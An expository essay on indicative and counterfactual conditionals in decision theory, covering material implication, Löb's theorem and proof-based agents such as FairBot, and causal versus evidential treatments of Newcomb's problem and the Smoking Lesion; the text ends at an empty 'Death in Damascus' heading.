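# Counterfactual and indicative conditionals in decision theory, and why proof-based agents need the distinction

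## Two kinds of "if", and an agent that acts on proofs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions. In nearly every version, the agent asks what happens if it takes each available action, then picks the action with the best result. The "if" in that question can be indicative or counterfactual. An indicative conditional, such as "if she took the early train, she is home by now", concerns how things actually are. A counterfactual conditional, such as "if she had taken the early train, she would be home by now", concerns how things would be on a supposition that may well be false. The two readings often agree. They differ most sharply for an agent that is a computer program and picks its actions by proving theorems about its own code.

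The philosopher Ernest Adams gave the standard example of the difference in 1970. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses, it is a pair of sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The evidence for both is the same. Somebody killed Kennedy in 1963, and as far as anyone knows it was Lee Harvey Oswald, acting alone. On that evidence the indicative is true, because if Oswald wasn't the killer, someone else was. The counterfactual is false, because there was no second gunman to take the shot. We assess the indicative by keeping the known fact of the killing and changing the culprit, but we assess the counterfactual by removing Oswald's shot, which removes the killing too. (Adams's own sentences ended in "no one else did"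 and "no one else would have", as Rott notes in *If Oswald had not killed Kennedy* (2016), so his verdicts are reversed.) The example depends on Oswald having acted alone, since someone who believes in a back-up sniper can accept both sentences.

Adams concluded that indicatives and counterfactuals are "logically distinct species", and Rott thinks this view is still very influential, perhaps dominant. Cumming and Winans (2021) disagree in *Counterfactuals and Abduction*. They trace the contrast to the auxiliary verb "would", which they say blocks reasoning backwards from evidence to its explanation. Somebody who sees that everyone at a bus stop is wearing a hat can say "if Pennie is at that bus stop, she is wearing a hat". To say "if Pennie were at that bus stop, she would be wearing a hat", the speaker has to know something about Pennie's habits. But the indicative "if Pennie is at that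 bus stop, she will be wearing a hat" also requires this knowledge, so the restriction can't be unique to counterfactuals. They may well be right about English, but some conditionals still allow the step from evidence back to explanation and others don't, whichever word is responsible.

Conditionals with "will", the kind people use to deliberate, are hard to classify, and theorists disagree about whether they belong with the indicatives or the counterfactuals. A man outside a building might tell his friend, "If you go in, you will get hurt." The friend stays out, and the roof falls in. The man then says, "If you had gone in, you would have got hurt," and seems to be repeating his earlier claim. Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true "if" part. A doctor can say "If Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" as an argument that Jones did take arsenic.

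### The logician's "if"

Formal logic has an "if" of its own, material implication, which was integral to the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879. Whether B→A is true depends only on whether B is true and whether A is true:

| B | A | B→A |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

So B→A means "either B is false or A is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) explains why this must be the truth table for the English "if", if any truth table fits it. When B is true and A is false, the conditional must be false, because otherwise we couldn't safely infer A from B and "if B, A". In each of the other three rows, the conditional is at least sometimes true. For example, "if it's a square, it has four sides" is true of an unseen figure whether the figure is a square, a rectangle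 or a triangle. A truth table allows only one entry per row, so the entry for each of these three rows must be "true".

When B is false, B→A is true whatever A is. Suppose that a woman never touched a certain wire. Then "she touched the wire → she got a shock" and "she touched the wire → she did not get a shock" are both true, whether or not the wire was live. Similarly, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018) point out in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* that any theory that contains ordinary propositional logic and proves that B is false also trivially proves B→A for every A.

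Philosophers disagree about whether the ordinary indicative is just material implication. The best argument that it is rests on how little one needs to know to assert an indicative. Someone who knows only that at least one of two balls in a bag is red can conclude "if the first isn't red, the second is", which is correct according to the truth table. The best argument against it comes from conditionals whose "if" part is unlikely. A voter might think that the Republicans will lose, and reject the claim that if they win they will double income tax. She seems sensible, but on the truth-functional reading she is contradicting herself, because anyone who thinks a Republican win unlikely must think "the Republicans win → they double income tax" likely.

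H. P. Grice replied that such conditionals are true but misleading to assert. This reply looks weak against the voter, because the problem is what she believes, and she need not assert anything. Jackson (1979) rejected the usual way of explaining the counterexamples away, but still defended the thesis that indicatives have the truth conditions of material implication. The dispute continues, and *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes the supposed faults to misapplication and misreading. There is also no rival account that everyone accepts.

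Writers on proof-based agents mostly sidestep this and write B→A for the indicative, which is natural because the arithmetic in which their agents prove things has no other "if". Material implication is normally harmless in mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says Frege was probably right to be content with it there, since its main defects don't show up. An agent that reasons about its own actions inside arithmetic is unusual because it has a practical interest in conditionals with false "if" parts.

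### Conditional probability

A different way to understand the indicative goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1929 described people arguing over "if B, will A?" as adding B hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and then judging A on that basis. Probability theory makes this exact with conditional probability:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

A fair die shows how far conditional probability can be from the probability of a material implication. Let B be "the roll is even" and A be "the roll is a six". B→A is false only on 2 and 4, so its probability is 4/6. The conditional probability of a six given an even roll is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The two differ because odd rolls make B→A true, while conditional probability excludes them. "Even → not six" has probability 5/6, so someone who read "if" as material implication would find both "if even,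 six" and "if even, not six" more likely than not. The matching conditional probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to one as they should.

The general relation takes one line of algebra on each side:

P(B→A) = 1 − P(B and not A)

P(A|B) = 1 − P(B and not A) / P(B)

Dividing by P(B) never makes the subtracted term smaller, so the probability of the material implication is never lower than the conditional probability, and it can be much higher when B is improbable. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks the probability that she declines, given an offer, is only 10%. The probability of "Sue gets an offer → Sue declines" is then 91%.

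As P(B) approaches zero, the probability of B→A approaches one for every A. When P(B) is zero, the formula leaves P(A|B) undefined. An agent that is certain it will not take some action therefore gets a useless answer from material implication and no answer from conditional probability. Replacing B→A with another statement doesn't solve this, because David Lewis proved in 1976 that no statement has a probability that always equals P(A|B), except in trivial cases with very few possibilities to distribute probability over.

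### Nearest worlds

The most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers comes from Robert Stalnaker and Lewis, who developed it separately around 1970. It ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been, by how close they are to the actual world. In Lewis's version, closeness is similarity. The counterfactual cf(A|B), "if B were so, A would be so", is true when A holds at all the nearest worlds where B holds. (This assumes that there are nearest worlds, rather than an endless run of ever closer ones.) The notation puts the consequent first, as P(A|B) does. Philosophers often write a box with an arrow instead, but logicians use the box for provability.

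In the nearest world where Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, Dallas is otherwise much as it was and has no other assassin, so nobody else kills him, which is the right result. The account also avoids the vacuous truths of material implication in ordinary cases. If a dry match stays in its box all day, "struck → did not light" is true only because nobody struck it. The counterfactual "if someone had struck it, it would not have lit" is false, because in the nearest worlds where someone strikes the match, there is oxygen in the room and the match lights.

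Adding a condition to the "if" part of a true counterfactual can make it false. "If someone had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true while "If someone had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the closest possible worlds without oxygen in the room are less similar to ours, and the match doesn't light in them. This never happens with material implication, since (B and C)→A is true whenever B→A is true.

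The weak point of this account is its notion of closeness between worlds. Nelson Goodman saw in 1947 that when we evaluate a counterfactual about a match, we implicitly hold some facts fixed (the oxygen, the dryness) and give up others (the match's staying unlit), and that it is hard to state which facts to hold fixed without relying on further counterfactuals. In W. V. Quine's example, we would say that Caesar, in command in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb if we were discussing his ruthlessness, but catapults if we were discussing his weaponry. Most theorists answer that context determines which worlds count as close, but they don't specify exactly how. The formal definition also makes cf(A|B) automatically true when no accessible world contains B, so the earlier problem of vacuous truth returns for strictly impossible suppositions.

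Causal decision theory, one of the main theories of rational choice, usually uses counterfactuals to compare actions. The nearest-worlds picture of counterfactuals is at least easy to apply to a human chooser. She might have reached for the other glass, and there are nearby worlds where she does. It is less obvious how to apply the picture to a program whose output follows from its code by arithmetic.

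### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to assign a number to every formula and every proof in such a theory. Under this coding, "p is a correct proof of S" becomes a relation between two numbers, and "there is a proof of S in PA" becomes a statement of arithmetic, usually written □S. PA can therefore prove things about its own proofs.

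The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three facts about □ which do most of the work:

1. If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
2. PA proves that if □(S→T) and □S, then □T.
3. PA proves that if □S, then □□S.

PA can prove "□S→S" ("if S is provable, then S") only when it can prove S itself. This is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Everything that PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so "□S→S" is true for every S, including those for which PA can't prove it.

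A discussion of Patrick LaVictoire's primer *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* uses 2+2=5 as an example. Since this equation is false, "2+2=5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5". If PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 2+2=5 is unprovable, which is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

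The proof of Löb's theorem is short, and it has an informal double that the Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, tells about Santa Claus. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that X is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its "if" part, so Santa Claus exists. That reasoning establishes that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. But this is X itself, so X is true, and Santa Claus exists. In English this is a paradox. With "provable" in place of "true" it is a theorem, and it needs one assumption, that PA proves □S→S:

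1. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a sentence X such that PA proves X ↔ (□X→S).
2. By the first two facts about □, PA proves □X → (□□X→□S).
3. PA also proves □X→□□X, by the third fact. Putting these together, PA proves □X→□S.
4. By assumption PA proves □S→S, so PA proves □X→S.
5. That formula is equivalent to X, so PA proves X, and therefore □X.
6. From □X and □X→S, PA proves S.

### A program that reasons about itself

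A program's output on a fixed input is settled, just as the hundredth digit of pi is. "This program outputs 1" is therefore a mathematical statement, and PA can express it. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues make the translation explicit by treating an agent as a formula of arithmetic and its source code as the number that encodes the formula.

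An agent that reasons about its own choice needs code that contains a description of itself. A technique called quining makes this possible without an infinite regress. The program stores a template of itself with a gap in it, along with an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the full text of the program. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this works for computable functions in general, and the diagonal lemma is the corresponding result for formulas.

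LaVictoire and colleagues use the technique to build players for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their FairBot reads the opponent's source code and cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot; otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself, since cooperation all round and defection all round both look stable. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. From FairBot's code PA proves □C→C, because a proof of C is exactly what makes FairBot cooperate. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of C, and the two copies cooperate. (This FairBot has unlimited power to find proofs, though a version that searches only up to some large finite length behaves the same way.)

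*New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of LaVictoire's primer, gives this kind of case as the reason the institute's researchers cite Löb's theorem so often. The theorem bears on what happens "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

In decision theory, a proof-based agent is a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, my utility is u", where its own source code stands in for "I" and u is a number measuring how good the outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. FairBot differs in that it looks for a proof about another agent's action.

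Because those proofs are in PA, the "if" in them is material implication. The agent's code determines its output, so it takes only one of the actions it compares. For each of the others, "I take action a" is a false statement of arithmetic, so "if I take action a, my utility is u" is true for every number u. While deliberating, the agent doesn't yet know which actions these are, and to find out, it needs to know what each action is worth. This raises the question of which "if" should connect an action to its value.

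## The case for choosing by counterfactuals

Causal decision theorists hold that this "if" should be counterfactual. In the classic statement of this view, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Gibbard and Harper argue that a person weighing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. The philosopher James Joyce took the same view in 1999, calling decision-making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor".

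The indicative is an untrustworthy guide to choice because an act can be a sign of a good result without helping to produce it. *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018) follows the philosopher Keith DeRose in illustrating this with a poker game. Gibbard had devised the game for a different debate, about whether "if A, B" and "if A, not B" can both be true. Sly Pete must decide whether to call or fold against Mr Stone. Pete's accomplice Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete, so Zack knows that Pete will call only if he holds the better cards. Zack can therefore say with confidence, "If Pete calls, he will win." In fact Pete's hand is the weaker one. If Pete took Zack's sentence as advice, he would call and lose his money. He needs to know that if he were to call, he would lose.

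Grammar alone doesn't determine whether a conditional is a good guide to choice. "If we take a cab, we won't be late for the concert" is an ordinary indicative and a good reason to take a cab. DeRose goes further and classes all the conditionals that people deliberate with as indicatives, though he thinks some of them are useless for deliberation. Causal theorists can grant much of this, because they claim that a conditional is fit to guide a choice when it describes what the act would bring about, however it is phrased.

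### Two ways of weighting an outcome

Both sides of the dispute calculate an act's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. They disagree about which probability to use. Here s is an outcome, described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and D(s) is how much she values it.

Evidential value: V(a) = the sum over all s of P(s|a) × D(s)

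Causal value: U(a) = the sum over all s of P(cf(s|a)) × D(s)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act with the highest V. V uses the weight P(s|a), the probability the agent would give to s on learning that she had done a, so it measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Causal decision theory (CDT), in Gibbard and Harper's version, says to choose the act with the highest U, which instead uses her probability, before she acts, that s would result if she did a. According to Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the idea behind the formula is that such counterfactuals track how effectively an act brings about an outcome.

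For most decisions the two weights are equal. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella gets the same answer from either formula, since carrying one is evidence of staying dry only because it keeps the rain off. The weights differ when an act and an outcome are correlated for some other reason, such as a common cause.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the closed box if and only if the forecast was that she would leave the $1,000 behind. She knows all this, and knows that the forecasts are 99% accurate for people who choose either way. The possible payoffs are:

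| | The million is there | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she values money in proportion to its amount. Given that she takes one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.99. Given that she takes both, it is 0.01. The evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

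V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. At these stakes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The causal calculation starts from the fact that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so its contents would be the same whichever choice she made. Let p be her present probability that the million is there. Then "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" has probability p, and so does "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000".

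U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of p, so it doesn't matter that p may fall as she becomes convinced that she will take both. In some other puzzles, such as Death in Damascus, the ranking of the acts does change with the agent's beliefs about what she will do.

An agent who is sure that she will take both boxes should set p at 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth 11,000 under both CDT and EDT. The theories differ on the value of one-boxing, the choice she isn't going to make. Under EDT it is worth 990,000, but under CDT it is worth 10,000, because the box in front of her is almost certainly empty. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), took Newcomb's problem and cases like it to show that the evidential theory gives wrong answers. He described one-boxing as an irrational policy of "managing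 the news", in which the agent arranges to receive good news about something she has no control over.

### Smoking Lesion

Many people find one-boxing attractive, so causal theorists often prefer a case in which acting to get good news looks clearly mistaken. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is pleasant and, in the usual version, harmless. A genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more inclined to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, although smoking doesn't cause it.

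Suppose that smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Suppose also that 80% of smokers have the lesion but only 20% of non-smokers do. If an agent takes these frequencies as her own conditional probabilities, V(smoke) = 10 − 80 = −70 and V(don't smoke) = −20, so abstaining is better by the evidential formula. But abstaining doesn't change whether she has the lesion. If q is her probability of having it, U(smoke) = 10 − 100q and U(don't smoke) = −100q, so smoking is better by 10 whatever q is.

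A statistician would call the lesion a confounder. Nobody running a health service would discourage a harmless habit merely because sick people tended to have it, and the causal theorist thinks an individual should reason about her own acts in the same way. One weakness of the example is that it depends on the agent treating her own decision as equally strong evidence of the lesion as a stranger's smoking. Someone who has already noticed her craving for cigarettes may learn little more about her genes from the decision itself.

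### Keeping the past where it was

Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't recommend two-boxing until someone says how to read the counterfactuals in it. English permits more than one reading. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, borrows an example from Frank Jackson in which two people stand on top of a high building with no safety net below. One says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that he has no wish to die, so he would survive a jump, because he would only jump with a net in place. Each remark sounds reasonable, yet they can't both be true in the same sense. On Gallow's diagnosis, the first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net and the second holds fixed his own wish to live. (Jackson himself thought that the second speaker had mistaken an indicative for a counterfactual.)

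The reply about the net is a backtracking counterfactual, one in which a difference at some time implies a difference at an earlier time. Using it to decide would be disastrous, because it implies that jumping is safe. Newcomb's problem has one too: "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would have got the million." If the predictor is infallible and we read every counterfactual this way, U(one box) is 1,000,000 and U(both boxes) is 1,000, so the causal formula gives the same result as the evidential one. CDT needs the other reading, on which the prediction would have been the same.

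*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that this other reading is the right one for the English sentence. If a man is known to be obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, we can truly say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But *Two-boxing is irrational* also allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that their conditional doesn't backtrack. If they do, they can no longer defend two-boxing just by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by "would". They have to argue that the stipulated conditional is the one that matters to a chooser, and they do this by appealing to control, since the agent can affect what comes after her choice but not what came before it.

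One way to make the stipulation exact is to use Lewis's ranking of possible worlds. In this ranking, the nearest worlds where the agent chooses differently match the actual world in every detail until shortly before the choice. Then a small, local violation of the actual laws of nature, which Lewis called a miracle, leads her to choose the other way, and events follow the laws from there. The prediction and the lack of a net are part of the shared history, so they stay the same. Some backtracking remains over the last moments before the choice, but it doesn't affect anything the predictor did. The miracle is awkward if the agent is betting on whether the laws hold. Such deterministic cases have a separate literature, in which *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) defends deliberation by counterfactuals.

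The other way uses a causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable depends on its direct causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the Smoking Lesion problem roughly like this, where "other factors" stands for different background conditions in each line:

- lesion := a function of other factors
- smoking := a function of lesion and other factors
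- cancer := a function of lesion, smoking and other factors
- utility := a function of smoking, cancer and other factors

The sign ":=" means that causation runs from right to left. To work out what would happen if an agent smoked, we delete the second equation and set smoking to "smokes" in the others, which is called an intervention. The equation for the lesion doesn't mention smoking, so the lesion stays as it was, and only the things downstream of smoking can change. (This version allows smoking to affect cancer. The usual one leaves smoking out of the third equation.) To find a conditional probability, we instead keep all the equations and look only at the agents who do smoke, an unusually large share of whom have the lesion.

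Sjölander defines EDT as maximising E(U|A=a), the average utility among agents who do a, and CDT as maximising E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention made everyone do a. In Newcomb's problem, the equation for the prediction doesn't contain the act, so the intervention doesn't change the prediction. *Decision theory*, an online essay on building these calculations into a program, points out that such a program has to assign the prediction one probability and use it for every act it considers.

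Both methods need information that conditional probabilities don't supply. Lewis needs a standard of closeness between worlds, and the modeller needs to know the direction of causation. Lewis hoped to explain causal dependence using counterfactuals, whereas Gallow thinks we must understand what an act influences before we can evaluate a causal counterfactual about it.

### When nothing definite would have happened

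The simple causal formula assumes that, for each act, one particular outcome would result. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows how the formula can fail without that assumption. Suppose someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took it, I would lose $99" and "if I took it, I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the causal value of the bet is zero and, by the formula, buying it is as good as walking away.

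Lewis's version avoids this. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the causal value becomes:

U(a) = the sum over all K of P(K) × V(a and K)

Lewis let a hypothesis specify what the chances would be if the agent did a, even where it can't specify which result would follow. For a fair coin, taking the bet would give an even chance of losing $99 or $100 under the relevant K, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

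Joyce doubted that even the chances are always definite. He thought there was no answer, for example, to how likely a child you never had would have been to become a dentist. He and Jordan Howard Sobel used a more general method called imaging, which takes each possible world and moves its probability to worlds where the agent does a, dividing it among several if necessary. In Newcomb's problem, imaging on one-boxing moves the probability of a world where the agent takes both boxes and the closed one is empty to a world where the agent takes only the closed box and it is still empty. Conditioning on one-boxing would instead discard the two-boxing worlds and scale up the rest, most of which contain the million. When it is definite what would happen, all these versions of CDT agree.

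### "Causal" or "counterfactual"?

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory built on counterfactuals is different from CDT "properly so-called", and better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is already on its way and will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause the breaking, but the window would break without it, so you have no reason to throw. Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT gets this right, but he objects that they do so by abandoning what he takes to be their guiding idea, that we should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

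Gallow answers that "cause" covers two relations here. Your throw would cause this particular breaking, which matters if someone wants to know who should pay for the glass. But whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks, and influence is what matters for deciding. Lewis and the other founders mostly wrote about influence and control, though they sometimes lapsed into talk of causes and effects.

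Another of Hedden's objections concerns acts you value for themselves. You like walks and cake, and tonight's dessert is already made, either cake or jello. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counts only the effects of an act would seem to ignore the pleasure of the walk. Gallow replies that Lewis's formula assigns value to the act and the dependency hypothesis together. If a walk and cake are worth 2 each, and there is an even chance of cake, then walking scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying at home scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so the theory recommends the walk.

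Gallow seems to have the stronger argument here. Hedden himself prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula, and even Brian Skyrms, the founder who most wanted to avoid unexplained counterfactuals, was willing to accept a counterfactual version of his theory. The name "causal" survived partly because Lewis and Joyce wanted to include people with other accounts of causal influence. Lewis said that the versions differed mainly in "emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz writes in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this too ecumenical when he was a young follower of the theory. There is still a real disagreement about whether chances can be definite where outcomes aren't.

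### Judging the theories by their results

Sjölander complains that writers on Newcomb's problem often call one theory better without saying what they are measuring, and proposes comparing theories by the average utility each would produce if a policy-maker made a whole population adopt it. If the agents' beliefs about the relevant averages are correct, and the theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads them to choose, CDT does at least as well as EDT, including in Smoking Lesion.

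Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the predictor may be able to detect which theory an agent follows. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Assume that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. CDT agents gain x by taking both boxes but lose zΔ on average because their closed boxes are empty more often, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor used only age and education, Δ would be zero and the CDT population would average $1,000 more per person. If the predictor were 99% accurate under either policy, Δ would be 0.98, and the EDT population would average $990,000 per person, compared with $11,000 for the CDT population.

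A causal decision theorist can accept all of these figures. Adopting a decision theory before the prediction is an act that affects the prediction, so CDT can recommend becoming a one-boxer in advance. Once the boxes are filled, CDT recommends taking both. The question of which theory to adopt is harder to separate from the question of which boxes to take if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program.

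Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximise her own counterfactual utility instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking suits 60% of people and abstaining suits the other 40%, and each person gets utility 1 from the option that suits her and 0 from the other. The mean utility is 0.6 if everyone goes by the average, since everyone then smokes, but 1 if everyone correctly judges which option suits her. Many causal theorists may have meant this all along, since the probabilities in Gibbard and Harper's formula are the agent's own.

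Sjölander thinks it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility for a single agent, because an act yields the same utility whether the agent chooses it or an outside intervention imposes it. That holds for the act the agent actually takes. But given all the background factors in a causal model, the equations determine what she does, so every other act has probability zero, and the conditional expectation of utility given any of those acts is undefined. We can still compute the counterfactual utility of such an act by replacing the equation for her choice with one that sets that act.

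## The case for choosing by ordinary conditionals

Evidential decision theorists think an agent can treat her own acts like any other supposition. To judge what follows if she studies tonight, she adds "I study tonight" to her beliefs and sees what else becomes likely, the method Ramsey described for conditionals in general. Richard Jeffrey built his decision theory on this idea, treating acts as ordinary propositions with their own probabilities, and Arif Ahmed has defended it at length.

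A common example is a student who can either study for tomorrow's test or go to a party. She would enjoy the party whether she passes or fails, so she would go if she gave passing the same probability whether she studied or went out. Suppose passing is worth 10 and the party 2, and she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies but only 20% if she goes out. Then V(study) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(party) = 0.2 × 10 + 2 = 4. CDT agrees that she should study, but the evidentialist reaches that conclusion without ranking possible worlds or drawing up a causal model.

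Causal theorists reply that learning that something is true differs from making it true. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) gives the example that learning your watch is a Rolex and not a Timex should make you think it more likely that you are rich, but buying a Rolex makes you poorer. An evidentialist can answer that most buyers already know their bank balance, so buying the watch gives them no new evidence about it. But in Newcomb's problem, the choice stays informative whatever else the agent knows about herself, and evidentialists accept one-boxing there.

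### Does "if" have a probability of its own?

The evidential formula weights an outcome s by P(s|a). It is natural to read this as the probability of the ordinary conditional "if I do a, s will result". The general claim that the two are equal is called Stalnaker's thesis:

P(if B, A) = P(A|B)

Krzyżanowska's *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* cites a lot of experimental evidence that people judge conditionals this way, though one later set of results suggests they do so only when B makes A more likely.

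If the conditional "if B, A" is a sentence with its own probability, Lewis's 1976 result is a problem for the thesis. A version of the proof takes a few lines. Call the conditional C, and assume that "A and B" and "B without A" both have nonzero probability. Assume also that the thesis still holds after the agent learns something new.

1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A).
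2. Suppose the agent learns A. By the thesis, her probability for C is now her probability for A given B, which is 1 because she is already certain of A. So P(C|A) = 1.
3. Suppose instead that she learns that A is false. By the same reasoning, P(C|not A) = 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(C) = P(A).
5. But the thesis also says that P(C) = P(A|B). Therefore P(A|B) = P(A).

This would mean that B is never evidence for or against A. But an even roll of a fair die is evidence for a six.

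Someone who thinks that indicatives are true or false, as they are on a nearest-worlds account, must therefore give up the thesis or reject another assumption in the proof. According to Krzyżanowska, the most common response has been to keep the thesis and deny that an indicative expresses a proposition. On this view, accepting "if B, A" is just assigning a high probability to A given B, and no further fact makes the sentence true or false.

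EDT works whether or not any sentence has the probability P(s|a), because its formula uses only that number. Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the probability that the sentence cf(s|a) is true, so it does need a sentence. A proof-based agent needs one too, because it can't prove a conditional probability that doesn't correspond to any statement.

### Conditionals with "will"

Keith DeRose defends ordinary conditionals by looking at how people talk when they deliberate. They say things like "if we don't paint the house, it will look shabby", which he classes as an indicative, along with "if we were not to paint the house, it would look shabby". Dohrn reviews the evidence for this classification in *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*. The two sentences about Oswald can differ in truth value, but it is hard to build such a pair about the future. For example, "If I put Eve in this situation,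 she will sin, but if I were to put her in it, she wouldn't" sounds like a contradiction.

In one of DeRose's examples of a useless indicative, Sophie is choosing between a seminary and the army. Choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that will almost certainly kill her before she is 40. She can accept "if I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40", but this gives her no reason to avoid the seminary, since she already either has the condition or doesn't. DeRose says the conditional rests on backtracking grounds. Sophie supposes that she goes, revises her view of her genes to explain why she went, and then reasons forward to an early death. He thinks deliberators should ignore conditionals with such grounds, and that the "were" form can mark a conditional as free of them. Replying to a critic, DeRose (2012) says that the "were" form and the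 indicative differ in literal content.

This position differs from EDT. If Sophie's choice is evidence of the condition, V includes that evidence, whereas DeRose's restriction excludes it and allows her to choose the seminary, as CDT does. He disagrees with Gibbard and Harper mainly about which English sentences express the considerations that should guide her.

Dohrn doubts that backtracking is what makes a conditional useless, and cites Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan thinks Paul should not press it, and Dohrn finds this hard to deny. Yet the reason not to press is that if Paul presses, he must have been a psychopath all along, which follows the same pattern as Sophie's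 reasoning. In a milder example, someone thinks she should visit an exhibition only out of love for the art. She realises that if she goes, it will be out of snobbery, so she stays at home.

Dohrn also argues that the bad advice in the poker game needn't involve backtracking. Zack knows that Pete's method is to call only when he has the better cards, and "if Pete calls, he will win" follows directly. The conditional is useless to Pete because he would have to abandon that method to act on it. Dohrn generalises that a conditional is useless to a deliberator if it is acceptable only so long as her deliberation doesn't depend on it. This test fits Pete's case well, but it fits Sophie's less clearly. DeRose stipulates that her choice would remain strong evidence even after she had heard about the connection, so her conditional might still be acceptable after she had used it.

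Krzyżanowska offers a different test. She thinks that reasoning backwards in time is harmless in itself, because good advice often depends on it. A speaker reaches "if Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" by imagining Malcolm in such a job and working back to what would have got him there. On her account, a conditional is useless when it relies on a step from the act to the best explanation of the act. "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel" relies on such a step, because wealth is the best explanation of the purchase. "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000" doesn't, and it is useful to anyone thinking of buying one.

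She adds that useful conditionals needn't be causal. In her example, "if you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog", buying the dog doesn't make it friendly. A causal theorist could fairly object that the choice of dog does influence whether the buyer gets a friendly one, which is all CDT requires. The Psychopath Button is a problem for Krzyżanowska's test as well as DeRose's, because Paul's reason for not pressing depends on the best explanation of his pressing, yet still looks like a good reason.

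### Death in Damascus

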